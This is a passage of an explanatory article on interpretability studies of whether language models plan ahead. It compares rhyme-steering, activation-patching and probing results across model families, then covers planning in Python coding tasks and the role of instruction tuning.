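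To see whether the sound also shapes the rest of the next line, they suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and amplified the features for a different one. The two largest models then ended the next line on the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, and other words in that line changed too. But the changed words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line again, still steering it towards the new rhyme, it succeeded as often with the original words as with the changed ones. By the researchers' definition, the models planned forward but showed no strong backward planning.

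A small minority of couplets were exceptions and contained features for one particular upcoming word, such as *night* shortly before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added features of this kind while models continued passages from simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. This suggests that the larger models sometimes plan a few words ahead.

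### Planning in every model, or in one

Two other studies in 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about rhyme. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. They averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with *sick*, did the same for lines that rhyme with *pain*, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token while the model wrote a couplet.

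One first line describes a house built of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B normally continued the second line with "every trick", but with steering it tended to write "sun and rain". The models produced the steered rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering, except for a couple that rhymed poorly even without it.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead towards its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme at close to the same rate. Steering had a similar effect in answers to questions, where steering a model from *eye* towards *heart* also made it write *a* instead of *an* more often.

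Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, and found that only Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at the newline and then uses it. In the larger models of all three families, a probe at the newline could often identify the rhyming word that the model would write about eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting words that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

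They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in *fright*, inserted activations from a run on the same line ending in *fear*, and counted how often the second line rhymed with *fear*. The table gives this frequency for some of the models, averaged over five such pairs of lines, with activations replaced at all layers at one position.

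| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word lost most of its influence around layer 30, while the newline's influence grew. The effect at the newline peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the newline. Replacing only what these heads pass on from the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads never changed it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other 13 models is very large.

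### What the disagreement is about

The two studies agree more in their measurements than in their conclusions. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline has a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, though Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. In the other models, both teams could change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line, except in the two smallest Qwen3 models that Ma and Rui tested. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores its plan at that word, while Ma and Rui take it to mean that the model keeps referring back to the word it has to rhyme with.

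Ma and Rui's interpretation seems better supported. Replacing the activations of *fright* with those of *fear* in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would also respond to that edit. The newline has no sound, so if it controls the rhyme, the model must have moved information there.

The newline might control the rhyme by holding only a sound, without the model having chosen a word, because both studies mostly counted any word with the right sound as a success. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models towards either *night* or *light*, which rhyme. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The researchers suggest that choosing a specific word in advance may emerge as models get larger, which would fit the clearer results for *rabbit* and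 *habit* in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The experiment with the deleted first line is better evidence of planning because it concerns the words before the rhyme. Its result seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's, but their test was probably less sensitive. They left the first line in place and kept steering while the model finished the couplet. Both choices push the model towards a rhyme regardless of the words before it, which could hide a modest contribution from those words.

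However, a model can pass Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line. If it chooses *rain* only after writing "sun", the words "sun and" are enough to make it produce *rain* again. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. These heads usually make a significant difference only near the end of the second line. This agrees fairly well with Hanna and Ameisen's finding about phrases like "in the night". Many models may start writing towards a rhyme a few words before they reach it.

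Jacopin's work shows that evidence for planning depends on where researchers intervene. The first version reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one poem, inserting a feature for *around* raised that word's probability from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.457, but only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. A model can respond to a change there without having planned the rhyme. In later experiments, the same intervention at the newline had no effect in either model, and Jacopin revised the claim.

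The loosest standard for planning requires no intervention. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning if probes can predict properties of its coming response, such as its length, from its activations on the prompt. Many of the models that Ma and Rui tested would pass a similar standard at the newline, but of these, only Gemma-3-27B seems to use the probed information in later computation.

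### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but the model improvised it, since features for *habit* affected the output only at the last word. Some of the features that led to *habit* responded to sounds like "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". A model can therefore produce a suitable rhyme from local cues that happen to combine when it reaches the last word.

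The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues chose 60 short Python problems from a standard set, using only ones that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. That version had been trained further to follow requests. Their method gave a clear result on 24 of the 60 tasks, with planning in 13 and improvisation in 11.

One planning task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the program must instruct the sorting function to use element 1. After naming the list, the model writes a comma to introduce this instruction, and a feature for the later *1* is already active at that point. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma is useful only because of the instruction that follows it, just as *an* is correct only because the next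 word is *accountant*.

To see what instruction tuning contributes, the researchers tested the base model, which had been trained only to predict text. It solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks about once in 80 times. The planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The tuned model's perfect score means little because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve.

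The base model failed one task that required the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Features for the 2 in this formula were active, but so were features for a minus sign, which led the model to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features restored the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines existing planning by helping the model settle on the right target. Maar and colleagues' measurements also tended to be higher in instruction-tuned models.

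### How much of a plan one word is

Choosing a later word fixes where a phrase will end but not how the model gets there. In some cases a model represents more than one possible ending, such as *rabbit* and *habit*, or the 2 and the minus sign. Nobody has shown that it chooses between them by working out how the line or program would turn out with each. The candidate that best fits the sound and topic could just have the strongest features. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the representation of a route weakens after the route runs into a wall. The closest result to such a comparison in language models comes from path-finding. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that activations carry more information about a correct route the model didn't take than about unrelated decoys, but this correlation doesn't show whether the model compared the two routes.

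Within model families, larger models fairly consistently choose articles better, rhyme more often and respond more to steering. But size doesn't explain why control of the rhyme moves to the newline in Gemma-3-27B and not in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The two models differ in design and training data, and none of these studies separates the effects of these differences. The studies also didn't compare models of the same size trained on text that was more varied or less varied, so they can't show whether diverse training favours planning.

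These studies suggest that language models learn to plan one kind of case at a time. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for rhymes contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen propose that a model learns to plan where a pattern is common and affects its training loss, after it has used up simpler ways to improve. Such planning resembles a collection of specialized skills more than a search procedure that works across many problems.

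Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that next-token training weakens the pressure to plan, for the same reason it hides the first step in star graphs. If the model wrongly predicts *a* during training, it is still given *an* as the next word, and it can go on to predict *accountant* without having prepared for it. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, so it would have to continue the sentence from the wrong article. They expect this to create more pressure to plan, but none of the rhyme and article studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.
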